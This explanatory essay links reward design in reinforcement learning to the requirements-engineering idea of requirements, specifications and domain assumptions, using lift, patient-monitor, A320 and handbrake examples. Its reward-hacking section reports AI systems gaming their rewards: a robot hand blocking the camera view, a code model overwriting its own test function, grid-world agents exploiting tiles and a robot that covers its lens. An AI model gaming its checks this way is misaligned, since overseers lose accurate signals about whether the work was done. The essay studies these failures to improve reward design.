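# Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions in reward design

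## Background: training by reward, and what goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Reward design is the work of choosing the reward function. It is hard because the score stands in for something people want, and a system can raise its score without achieving that goal. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has older terms for this kind of gap. It distinguishes requirements (what people want to become true in the world), specifications (what the machine must do at its interface) and domain assumptions (what everyone takes to be true of the world regardless of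 what the machine does). Whether a reward function fits these terms depends on some details of how the training works.

### Agent, environment and reward

The system being trained is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and selects an action, such as driving forward. The environment then changes, partly because of the action, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number however complicated the task. An observation may leave out much of the environment's actual state. For example, a robot with a camera at knee height cannot see the top of a table.

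By convention, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, including the robot's wheels, its camera and the computation of the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning, remarks that people seldom take this convention literally. But the reward computation is literally part of the environment, because something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to produce the reward.

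A policy is the rule by which the agent selects actions. In current systems it is a neural network that takes in observations and gives each possible action a probability. The return is the total reward over a run. For tasks without a natural end, designers usually discount later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward counts about 39% as much as the first. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The goal of training is therefore to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all runs.

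The training procedure runs the current policy many times, compares the returns, and adjusts the network to make the actions in the better runs more probable. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so the designer has to be able to score the result but does not have to know how to produce it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for moving the mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

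The great attraction of training by reward is that it can find good solutions that designers never thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of the game so badly that some players suspected an operator's error. It turned out to be a brilliant move. AlphaGo's designers could not have written it into the program, because they didn't know it. But the same procedure can also find bad solutions that designers never thought of, as long as those solutions score well.

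### The same method for language models

A language model fits the scheme with little change. The model is the policy, the prompt x takes the place of the observation, and the response y is the action. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to adjust the model so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty, in which KL measures how far the model's response probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model and β sets the penalty's weight. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the other differences from the classical set-up. Training starts from a model that has already learned from text, whereas a classical agent starts from random behaviour. One reward covers the whole response, so there are no later steps to discount.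 When the model works as an agent that runs code or moves through a simulated world, the task again has many steps.

The number can come from several sources. For mathematics and programming, a checker can often supply it. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which r is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker can be a suite of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves correctly.

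Most writing has no such checker, so developers rely on human judgment. People can rate responses or say which of two they prefer, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs a great many scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore collect a limited set of judgments and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the responses. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the reward model serves as the environment for the rest of the training. During that stage, the language model is trained on predictions of what people would prefer, without anyone reading its responses.

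In a newer arrangement, a general-purpose language model grades responses against a written list of criteria. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the grader was GPT-5.4 Mini, and it judged every criterion for each of eight responses per prompt. The main criteria had weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3 according to severity, and another group counted only as penalties. The reward was the weighted fraction of criteria satisfied, with a floor at zero. Somebody had to choose those weights, which are as much a part of the reward function as the grader is.

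### Why designers reward a substitute

For any task, we can imagine two reward functions: the true reward, which would express what the designers want, and the proxy reward, which they actually use in training. Designers don't set out to use a proxy, so a new reader may wonder why they don't just reward what they want.

One reason is the time it takes to measure the real aim. Amodei and colleagues suppose that the real aim for an office-cleaning robot is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. No one can do that for each of many thousands of training runs, but a computer can quickly check whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

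Sometimes the real aim is easy to check but almost never achieved. In the dungeon game NetHack, a player wins by bringing an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent almost never gets one, so a reward only for winning would be zero on nearly every run and leave the agent nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the game's score instead, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of going for the amulet. Other aims are hard to write down at all, and Dharna and colleagues give the example of keeping a suitably polite tone.

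Another difficulty would remain even with more money. The aim usually concerns the state of the world, but the agent and its reward computation have access only to observations. Amodei and colleagues note that, in theory, there is always a reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. That function tends to depend in complicated ways on everything that happened before, so designers can rarely use it. Designers instead pick a simple signal that usually accompanies the outcome they want.

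### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on the proxy reward in a way that fails the designers' purpose. Many researchers also call it specification gaming. Amodei and colleagues describe it as gaming an objective with solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but miss the designer's intent. Their definition is informal and depends on the word "intent". In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues later gave a formal definition that compares how the proxy and the true reward rank the available policies.

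Reward hacking, despite its name, does not require any intent to cheat. If an odd behaviour happens to earn a high return, training makes it more probable, just as it would if the agent had done the task as intended, because the return does not show which of the two produced it.

In one well-known case, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips came closer to success. The judges saw only one camera angle, and the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

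Language models show the same pattern. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites models whose text scored very highly with the learned reward model but badly with human raters. Tests are harder to exploit than a reward model, and *Soft-SVeRL* describes test-based rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. But that depends on whether the policy can change the checker. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on programming problems and could overwrite the function that ran its tests. It learned to do so in every observed run, and did so 79% of the time in the evaluation.

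In most real systems no one can measure the true reward, so it is hard to say how far it differs from the reward the agent receives. Researchers can measure both in toy worlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In one world the agent should water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes all the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden reward. These scores are consistent with the model exploiting the bucket but don't prove it, because the prompt did not tell the models what the task was, the best possible scores are roughly 55 observed and 15 hidden, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct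 had no gap between its two scores.

Their training results are stronger evidence. In a boat-racing world, the designers want completed laps, but the observed reward comes from crossing certain tiles in the right direction. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum and showed no gap between observed and hidden reward. Training on the observed reward produced the gap. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over a single tile, and their observed reward rose to about 22 while their hidden reward ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for a policy that completes laps.

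### A robot that cleans, or covers its lens

A simpler example is the fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use in their paper. They point out that if the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might just close its eyes. The version below is a similar thought experiment with invented numbers.

An office robot has a vacuum, an arm, a cloth and a camera. Its designers want a clean floor. A program examines each camera image for dirt, and the reward function is r = 1 if the program detects no dirt in the current image and r = 0 otherwise. Each run lasts 100 steps and begins with a dirty floor.

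Suppose that cleaning the floor takes 20 steps. A policy that cleans earns nothing until it finishes, then 1 on each of the remaining 80 steps, for a return of 80. Hanging the cloth over the lens takes one step. Every image after that is black, so the program detects no dirt and the return is 99. If the true reward were 1 for each step on which the floor really is clean, the cleaning policy would still score 80, and the policy that covers the lens would score 0. If people walk in with muddy shoes halfway through, the cleaning policy loses reward until it has cleaned again, while the policy that covers the lens still earns 1 on every step.

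The robot can learn to cover its camera without planning to deceive anyone. Early in training its actions are close to random, and on some runs the cloth ends up over the camera. Those runs have unusually high returns, so the training procedure makes the movements that led to them more likely. After enough runs, the robot covers its camera as soon as it starts.

The case is puzzling because the floor is still dirty even though every part worked correctly. The camera delivered an accurate image of the inside of a cloth. The program correctly found no dirt in that image, the reward function returned the value its one line prescribes, and the training procedure raised the expected return.

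Suppose an office-cleaning robot is given reward when its camera detects no dirt, and it covers the lens. An engineer writing up the incident would want to know which statement to correct. The engineer would have to work out whether "give reward when the camera detects no dirt" is a wish about the office, an instruction to the machine, or something else, and which statement was false or had never been written down.

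## Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions defined

The engineer with the covered camera needs a way to sort statements. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed one in the 1990s, when both were at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Zave recalls that they were puzzled by basic issues, such as what it means to refine a requirement, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. They set out the full scheme in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) and condensed it, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000). The scheme is still in use. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to machine learning systems, with a car's automatic brakes as the example.

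### The machine and its environment

Developers build the machine, which *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines as a general-purpose computer plus the software that turns that computer into the device somebody needs. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with, and where people will see and judge the machine's effects. For software that controls a lift, the environment includes the shaft, motor, doors, buttons and passengers. The boundary between the machine and the environment depends on who is building what. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

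Here the "environment" is whatever the developers find already in place and do not build. The term has a slightly different meaning in reinforcement learning, where it covers whatever the agent cannot change at will.

The machine and the environment can affect each other only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. When the lift's software switches on the motor, there is a single event, even if the programmers and the manufacturer of the switch have different names for it. The "on" state of the sensor at floor 2 is a state of both a device in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory. Most of the world is not shared. If a passenger gets tired of waiting and walks off, the machine has no part in that event.

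Sharing an event is different from controlling it. The machine controls the motor switch, while the environment controls the floor sensor, because only the movement of the lift car can change it. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) hold that control of an event is never shared. If either the machine or a person can start a certain kind of event, Jackson and Zave treat it as two kinds, one for each.

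### Wishes and facts

A requirement, R, is a condition on the environment that people want to make true by installing the machine. A domain assumption, D, is a condition on the environment that people take to be true however the machine behaves. Jackson borrows two terms from grammar, calling a requirement optative because it expresses a wish and a domain assumption indicative because it states a fact, or what people believe to be one.

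In the lift example, the customer wants the lift to come to a floor when someone there presses the button. Jackson lists several facts about the equipment. If the motor comes on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and a quarter of an inch above it. If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts. The machine can't directly access the car's position, but these facts let it bring the car to a floor by starting the motor, waiting for the sensor to come on, and stopping the motor. The car then comes to rest about a quarter of an inch below the floor.

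According to Jackson, domain assumptions (D) and requirements (R) both describe the world with the machine installed and running, rather than the world now and the world later. They differ in that the environment guarantees D by itself, while the machine has to guarantee R. Since a new system usually changes its surroundings, D is partly a forecast, and Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to forecast.

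The same sentence can express a wish or a fact. "Nobody gets into the zoo without paying" is a wish to the people who program the zoo's turnstile. Once the turnstile works, the sentence states a fact, and an accountant could use it as a domain assumption when estimating the zoo's income from visitor numbers. Jackson and Zave therefore label each description as a wish or a fact instead of relying on its grammar.

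People also have to decide how far beyond the machine a requirement should extend. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile project is about controlling a turnstile, admitting visitors or the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, perhaps the developers should recommend selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. Jackson and Zave recommend first listing the phenomena that the descriptions will mention, such as pushes, entries and coins, with an informal account of how to recognise each one. This keeps the subject from changing partway through, though it doesn't prove that the customer has chosen the right subject.

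Early textbooks distinguished a requirement from a design by asking whether a statement was about what the system does or how it does it. Easterbrook (2004) points out in *What are requirements?* that the "how" of a whole system, its division into components, becomes the "what" for the people who build each component. Asking whether a statement is about the world or about the machine avoids this problem.

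### From requirement to specification

A specification, S, is also a wish, but a wish about the machine. It is a condition on the machine's behaviour, stated only in terms of shared phenomena. "Start the motor, wait for the floor sensor, stop the motor" could be part of one. It doesn't mention passengers, or even the car. The argument that a machine like this will give the customer what the customer wants is called the satisfaction argument:

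D, S ⊨ R

This means that whenever the domain assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified, the requirement is true too. Bennaceur and colleagues use the same letters. R is either met or not met in this formulation, and *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) points out that the formulation gives no criteria for comparing two solutions that both meet R.

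Jackson insists that the sign in the middle stands for entailment, not an ordinary "if … then". Entailment means that a reader must be able to deduce R from D and S without knowing anything else about the environment, so any fact needed for the deduction has to appear in D, where people can check it. An ordinary "if D and S are true, then R is true" might be correct only because of some unwritten fact about the lift, in which case the sentence is itself another claim about the environment.

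Jackson requires that a specification mention only shared phenomena, and that people be able to show, without appealing to any property of the environment, that some machine can satisfy it. In practice, the specification can be broken down into instructions of two forms: when a certain condition holds, cause a certain event within a certain time; or, when it holds, do not permit the event. The condition may depend only on the past history of shared phenomena, and the machine must control the event. A programmer can then write a lift's control program without knowing anything about lifts.

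The turnstile example shows how much work it can take to state a requirement precisely. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying and everyone who has paid to be able to enter. Coins and entries don't have to alternate, since a teacher may pay for a whole class and then send the children through. So the first wish means that the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins.

The requirement that entries never exceed coins is not yet a specification. The turnstile has electrical signals for a coin, a push on the barrier, locking and unlocking, but none for a visitor passing through, so entries are not shared phenomena. The machine also cannot make anyone insert a coin, so it can only keep entries from exceeding coins by preventing entries.

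Jackson and Zave get from the wish to the machine by using facts about the turnstile. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through. Entries therefore never exceed pushes, and it is enough for the machine to ensure that pushes never exceed coins:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

This is stricter than what the customer asked for, but Jackson and Zave cannot avoid it, because after a push the barrier keeps turning by itself and the machine can no longer stop the visitor. Visitors control the pushes, so Jackson and Zave also need the fact that nobody can push a locked barrier. They know this only for lock and unlock signals that alternate. If the machine sent two lock signals in a row, the turnstile might ignore one or break. They make no assumption about that case and specify that the machine must always alternate the signals.

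The remaining conditions concern only signals that the machine sends and receives. The machine must not unlock the barrier while the number of pushes equals the number of coins. When a push uses up the last coin, it must lock the barrier before anyone can push again. The turnstile's hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the machine has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. Waiting for part of that time is better than locking at once, since another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary. To meet the customer's other wish, the machine must unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds of a payment made while it is locked, and must not lock it while there is credit left.

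Some requirements cannot be met by programming the machine alone. Jackson imagines a lift customer who wants a request cancelled if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to state precisely, but an ordinary lift has no way to detect which passenger pressed which button or who has just left. Someone would have to change the lift itself, which Jackson calls environment engineering.

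### The patient monitor

The reference model of 2000 has five artefacts. Besides D, R and S there are the program, P, and the programming platform, M, which is the hardware and basic software that the program runs on. The program and the platform together make up the machine. Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave illustrate the five with a hospital monitor:

- R: if the patient's heart stops, a nurse is notified.
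- D: if the heart stops, the sound from the patient's chest falls below a certain threshold for a certain time. There is always a nurse close enough to hear the buzzer at the nurses' station.
- S: if the sound from the chest falls below the threshold for that time, sound the buzzer.
- M: a computer with a sensor that picks up sound from the chest and a buzzer that a program can switch on.
- P: the code that reads the sensor and decides when to switch on the buzzer.

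The satisfaction argument has three steps. If the heart stops, the domain assumption about hearts implies that the chest goes quiet. The specification then implies that the machine sounds the buzzer, and the domain assumption about nurses implies that somebody hears it. The machine performs only the second step, and the requirement mentions neither the chest sound nor the buzzer, which are the two things the machine deals with directly.

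The model sorts phenomena into four groups by who controls them and who can see them. "Seeing" an event here means only taking part in it.

| In the patient monitor | Who controls it | Who can see it | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat; the nurse | Environment | Environment only | e_h |
| The sound from the chest | Environment | Both | e_v |
| The buzzer | Machine | Both | s_v |
| Sensor data stored in memory | Machine | Machine only | s_h |

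The subscripts h and v stand for hidden and visible. Domain assumptions and requirements may mention anything except s_h, because what happens in the computer's memory doesn't matter to the hospital. Descriptions of the program and the platform may mention anything except e_h, because the program has no direct access to the heartbeat. A specification may mention only e_v and s_v, the chest sound and the buzzer, so both a doctor and a programmer can read it.

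Neither R nor S rules out false alarms, so a monitor that buzzed all day and night would satisfy both. A hospital would presumably also want the buzzer to sound *only* if the heart has stopped. The argument for that would need a new domain assumption, that the chest never goes quiet for any other reason. This assumption is much easier to doubt, because the sensor might slip off.

### Specifications that are adequate but empty

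Gunter and colleagues turn the satisfaction argument into a formula that they call adequacy. In it, e stands for everything the environment controls and s for everything the machine controls:

for all e and s: D ∧ S ⇒ R

Here ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The condition for the finished machine is the same, with M ∧ P in place of S.

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so if D and S contradict each other, the formula is true whatever the requirement is. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) therefore lists the consistency of D and S as a separate condition, and notes that without it every inconsistent specification becomes a solution.

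An invented detail about the buzzer shows how this could happen by accident. Suppose the buzzer needs a tenth of a second to get going, so that a shorter pulse of current produces no sound. D then includes the fact that no buzz lasts less than a tenth of a second. Now compare two specifications:

- S1: when the chest sound falls below the threshold, sound the buzzer for one minute, and otherwise keep it silent.
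- S2: when the chest sound falls below the threshold, sound the buzzer for one thousandth of a second, and otherwise keep it silent.

S1 is fine. S2 requires a buzz that cannot occur, yet it is adequate. If D and S2 are both true, the chest sound never falls below the threshold, because if it did, an impossible buzz would have to occur. It follows that the heart never stops, so the requirement is met because there is nothing to notify a nurse about. In a real hospital, when a patient's heart stopped, the program would send its tiny pulse, the buzzer would stay silent and nobody would come.

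Requiring that D and S can be true together in at least one situation is too weak to exclude S2, because D and S2 can both be true when the patient is well. A stronger condition is that, for every chest sound that can occur, S permits at least one response that the world allows. This excludes S2 but still admits the specification S1 ∨ S2, which means "do S1 or S2", because the world always allows the response that S1 prescribes. A programmer could then build S2 and still satisfy the specification.

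So the condition has to cover every response that the specification permits. Gunter and colleagues call it relative consistency:

for all e_v: (∃ e_h, s. D) ⇒ [ (∃ s. S) ∧ (for all s: S ⇒ ∃ e_h. D) ]

The sign ∃ means "there is". The part before the arrow limits the condition to chest sounds that can occur under the domain assumptions, D. For each of these sounds, the specification must permit at least one response by the machine, and every response it permits must be compatible with D in some state of the heart and the nurse. S1 meets this condition, but S1 ∨ S2 fails because it permits the thousandth-of-a-second buzz when the chest goes quiet, and no state of the heart and the nurse makes that buzz compatible with D.

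### Who answers for what

With the specification in the middle, Gunter and colleagues can divide the work between a buyer and a programmer. The buyer answers for the specification. It has to be adequate, so that a machine that follows it will bring about the requirement, and it has to be relatively consistent with the domain assumptions, so that it never permits the impossible. The programmer answers for the program, and has to show this:

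for all e_v: (∃ s. S) ⇒ [ (∃ s. M ∧ P) ∧ (for all s: M ∧ P ⇒ S) ]

That is, whenever the specification permits some response, the program running on its platform must give one, and it must never give a response that the specification does not permit. The formula contains neither D nor R, so the programmer of the patient monitor does not need to know anything about hearts.

If the buyer and the programmer have both done their part, the whole system is adequate. In any situation where the domain assumptions D are true and the program is running on its platform, the specification S permits some response to the chest sound, because the buyer has established relative consistency. The programmer's formula then guarantees that the specification permits whatever the machine does, so S is true. Since D and S are both true, R is true by the buyer's adequacy condition. Relative consistency also carries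 over to the program, because every response it gives is among those the buyer has already checked.

The division also makes it possible to assign blame. If the chest goes quiet and the buzzer stays silent under S1, the fault lies with the programmer or the platform the programmer relied on. The programmer is not at fault if the buzzer sounds as specified but no nurse is there to hear it, because the failure then comes from a false assumption on the buyer's side.

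None of these formulas can show that D is true, or that R is what the hospital wanted. Easterbrook makes the same point by distinguishing verification from validation. Verification means checking that the program satisfies the specification, and that the specification satisfies the requirements, assuming that the domain properties hold. Easterbrook thinks that people could conceivably automate the check of a program against a sufficiently precise specification. Validation means checking that we found all the relevant requirements and domain properties, which people do by comparing what they have written down with the world. Formal proof can't help with validation, because the world is not a formal object. Jackson remarks that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases.

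### The four-variable model

In *Functional documents for computer systems*, Parnas and Madey (1995) present a related scheme that uses four sets of variables instead of the three kinds of statement. Monitored variables are the quantities that users want the system to measure, and controlled variables are the quantities it is supposed to influence. The other two sets are the inputs and outputs in the computer's registers. The relation NAT (for nature) contains the combinations of monitored and controlled quantities that the environment allows, and the relation REQ contains those that a correctly working system may produce. Three more relations connect the monitored quantities to the inputs (IN), the inputs to the outputs (SOF, the software) and the outputs to the controlled quantities (OUT). The software is acceptable if everything that NAT, IN, SOF and OUT jointly allow is also in REQ. NAT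 corresponds to D, and REQ to R. The main difference is that sensors and actuators have their own relations, so in the patient monitor the link between the heartbeat and the sensor reading would belong to IN. Parnas and Madey add in a footnote that engineers frequently cannot measure the variable that users care about and have to measure a related one. They still advise writing the documents in terms of the variable that users care about, which for the monitor is the heartbeat and not the sound.

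## How a false domain assumption defeats a correct specification

The patient monitor uses sound from the patient's chest because it cannot sense the heartbeat directly. Similarly, an airliner's braking system should act when the aircraft is on the ground, but it receives only sensor readings. Neither system learns, so any failure must come from something people wrote down or forgot to write down.

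### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. One of the two pilots and a passenger died. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) found that the aircraft had been serviceable.

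An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. Spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' exhaust forwards. The third means is the wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could cause a crash, so the system keeps them shut until its sensors indicate a landing. The rules were:

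- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers in both main landing gear legs compress, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if the shock absorbers in both main legs compress.
- The wheel brakes work once the wheels on both legs exceed 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

It takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber.

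The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a tailwind well above the permitted 10 knots. To counter a crosswind, the pilot landed banked to the right, and the right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the wheel brakes at once, but they didn't work. Four seconds after touchdown the reverser levers were at full, also without effect. The left leg registered contact only after nine seconds, 755 metres further on. The spoilers and reversers then began to move, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

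In the satisfaction argument D, S ⊨ R, the requirement (R) is that spoilers and reversers be available to the pilots when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway. The specification (S) is the set of rules about shock absorbers and wheel speed. The domain assumption (D) is that the sensors give the signals these rules require exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. For nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway but the sensors did not give those signals, so D was false even though the machine followed its specification.

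Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, his account of Michael Jackson's work, uses the accident as an example of a correct derivation from a wrong assumption. He suggests that the designers may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This is false when the plane aquaplanes, because a film of water separates the tyres from the runway and the wheels don't spin up to the plane's speed.

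### What the aquaplaning account leaves out

The assumption about wheels can't explain the behavior of the reversers, because the reverser rule did not use wheel speed. It only partly explains the behavior of the spoilers, because the spoiler rule required wheels on both legs to turn, and the left wheels were off the runway for some of those nine seconds.

The shock absorbers failed to compress for a different reason. Clive Leyman, an engineer who had earlier worked with Airbus, modelled the landing in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996), using official data and estimates where the data had gaps. In his model, the wings still carried about 49.5 tonnes when the nose wheel touched down at 149 knots. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, less than the 12.6 or so needed to compress both shock absorbers. Leyman calculates that even a landing with level wings would have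 delayed the braking sequence by about four seconds. The assumption that an aircraft on the runway rests heavily on its wheels was therefore also false.

Either of the two conditions is enough for the spoilers to deploy, but this is a limited safeguard because high airspeed could prevent both from being met. The high airspeed kept the load off the wheels, and lightly loaded wheels with worn tyres on standing water are very likely to aquaplane.

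The assumption about the shock absorbers was roughly true for the landings that the manuals permitted. Leyman calculated that it holds for landings at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots extra and Airbus's allowed 15. The 3-knot margin over Lufthansa's limit is small in gusty weather. The aircraft was 29 knots above normal when it passed 50 feet.

It is harder to say how much of the accident the false assumptions explain. Leyman puts the full stopping distance at 3,160 metres. Removing only the delay in braking reduces it to 2,745 metres, and keeping the delay but limiting the excess speed to 20 knots reduces it to 2,700 metres. Either distance would have fitted on the runway. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the design of the braking system as an influence on their actions.

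Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the official report with a graph of causes. They count one event as a causal factor of another if the second would not have happened without the first, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Their graph has sixteen starting points, three of which they mark as doubtful. The sixteen include the braking logic and the earth bank, although the official statement of causes omits the bank. A false domain assumption therefore explains why the brakes came on late, but only partly explains why two people died.

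### The handbrake, line by line

Van Lamsweerde's own running example is small enough to write out in full. A car's designers want the handbrake to release by itself when the car sets off. The controller receives a signal about the engine's speed and can send a command to the brake. With ⇔ for "if and only if", the statements are:

- R: engine speed is rising ⇒ handbrake is released
- S: motor.Regime = 'up' ⇒ handBrakeCtrl = 'off'
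- D1: motor.Regime = 'up' ⇔ engine speed is rising
- D2: handBrakeCtrl = 'off' ⇔ handbrake is released

R refers only to the car, while S refers only to two variables at the controller's interface. D1 and D2 are accuracy assumptions about a sensor and an actuator, respectively. Under each, a condition at the interface holds exactly when the state it represents holds.

The proof is valid and takes two substitutions. We use D1 to replace the left-hand side of S, which gives "engine speed is rising ⇒ handBrakeCtrl = 'off'". We then use D2 to replace the right-hand side, which gives R.

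Now suppose the car is standing on a slope on a hot day with its engine running. The air conditioner starts, which raises the engine speed. The controller receives 'up' and sends 'off', and the brake releases although the driver has not touched the accelerator.

It takes some care to say which statement was false. D1 and D2 were both true: the engine speed really was rising, and the command really did release the brake. R was true as well. The trouble is that R was only a means to something else. People want the brake to release when the driver wants to start, and van Lamsweerde connects this wish to the engine by a chain:

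handbrake is released ⇔ engine speed is rising ⇔ accelerator is pressed ⇔ driver wants to start

The air conditioner breaks the middle link. An accuracy assumption can therefore fail even when every device works perfectly, because the measured quantity has a cause that nobody thought of.

### Why a substitute signal always brings an assumption

Both examples replace a condition the machine can't observe with one it can, which always requires an extra assumption.

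Let the requirement R be C ⇒ T, where C is a condition that the machine cannot observe and T is what should then happen. The specification S has to use some shared signal M instead and prescribe M ⇒ T. Suppose the domain assumptions D neither connect C with M nor guarantee R without a machine. Then C can be true while M and T are both false, which is consistent with D and satisfies S but violates R. So D and S do not entail R until someone adds a connection, at least C ⇒ M.

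Likewise, at the output, if the machine can only send a command, D has to connect the command with the outcome. Van Lamsweerde's (2012) course slides, *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, present both cases as standard patterns. Each pattern replaces a requirement with a new requirement about the observable or controllable condition and a statement that this condition is equivalent to the original one.

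The handbrake proof needs only one direction of each equivalence, such as "if the engine speed is rising, the signal is 'up'". The converse matters when the machine must also refrain from acting, as the A320's had to in flight. "If the signal is present, the aircraft is on the ground" protects against spoilers opening in the air. "If the aircraft is on the ground, the signal is present" makes the brakes available, and it failed at Warsaw. Making one implication more reliable often makes the other less so. Requiring both legs to compress makes a false signal in flight less likely but a missing signal on the ground more likely. Leyman notes that the later A330 and A340 required only one main leg and the nose leg.

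A better sensor changes the assumption but rarely removes it. Van Lamsweerde's slides give the example of a train whose doors must stay closed while it moves. The controller's rule mentions only the measured speed and a variable for the state of the doors. Deriving the requirement from the rule takes three assumptions: the train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero, the measured speed equals the physical speed, and the doors are closed exactly when the variable has the value 'closed'.

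These assumptions are easy to miss because people use the same name for the signal and the outcome. According to the crew manual quoted in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995), the A320's spoilers extend at main landing gear touchdown. The actual rules refer to shock absorbers and wheel speeds rather than to touchdown itself, which is an event in the world. A pilot can't tell from the manual that these signals can fail to match the event. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* recommends listing a second variable for every condition in the environment, with "sensed-" in front of its name. Touchdown and sensed touchdown then appear as separate items, so a reader can ask what guarantees that they agree.

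### Properties, hypotheses and expectations

Van Lamsweerde distinguishes domain assumptions by what is supposed to make them true. A domain property holds because of a natural law or a physical constraint. For example, a train's doors are either open or closed. A domain hypothesis also describes the world, but it may fail. His example is that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. An expectation prescribes the behavior of a person or device outside the machine, for example that drivers press the accelerator if they want to start. The machine can't enforce an expectation, but somebody else may be able to, by training people or giving them a procedure.

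The classification affects what engineers can do about a doubtful assumption. They can't change a natural law, but they can test a hypothesis and back up an expectation with rules.

The statement about the A320's wheels shows how easy it is to misclassify an assumption. Van Lamsweerde calls it a wrong domain property. By his own definitions, it seems closer to a domain hypothesis that somebody mistook for a law, since it holds on a dry runway but can fail on a flooded one. The assumption about the shock absorbers depended partly on an expectation that pilots would keep to the limits on approach speed and tailwind, but the tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots.

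### Obstacle analysis

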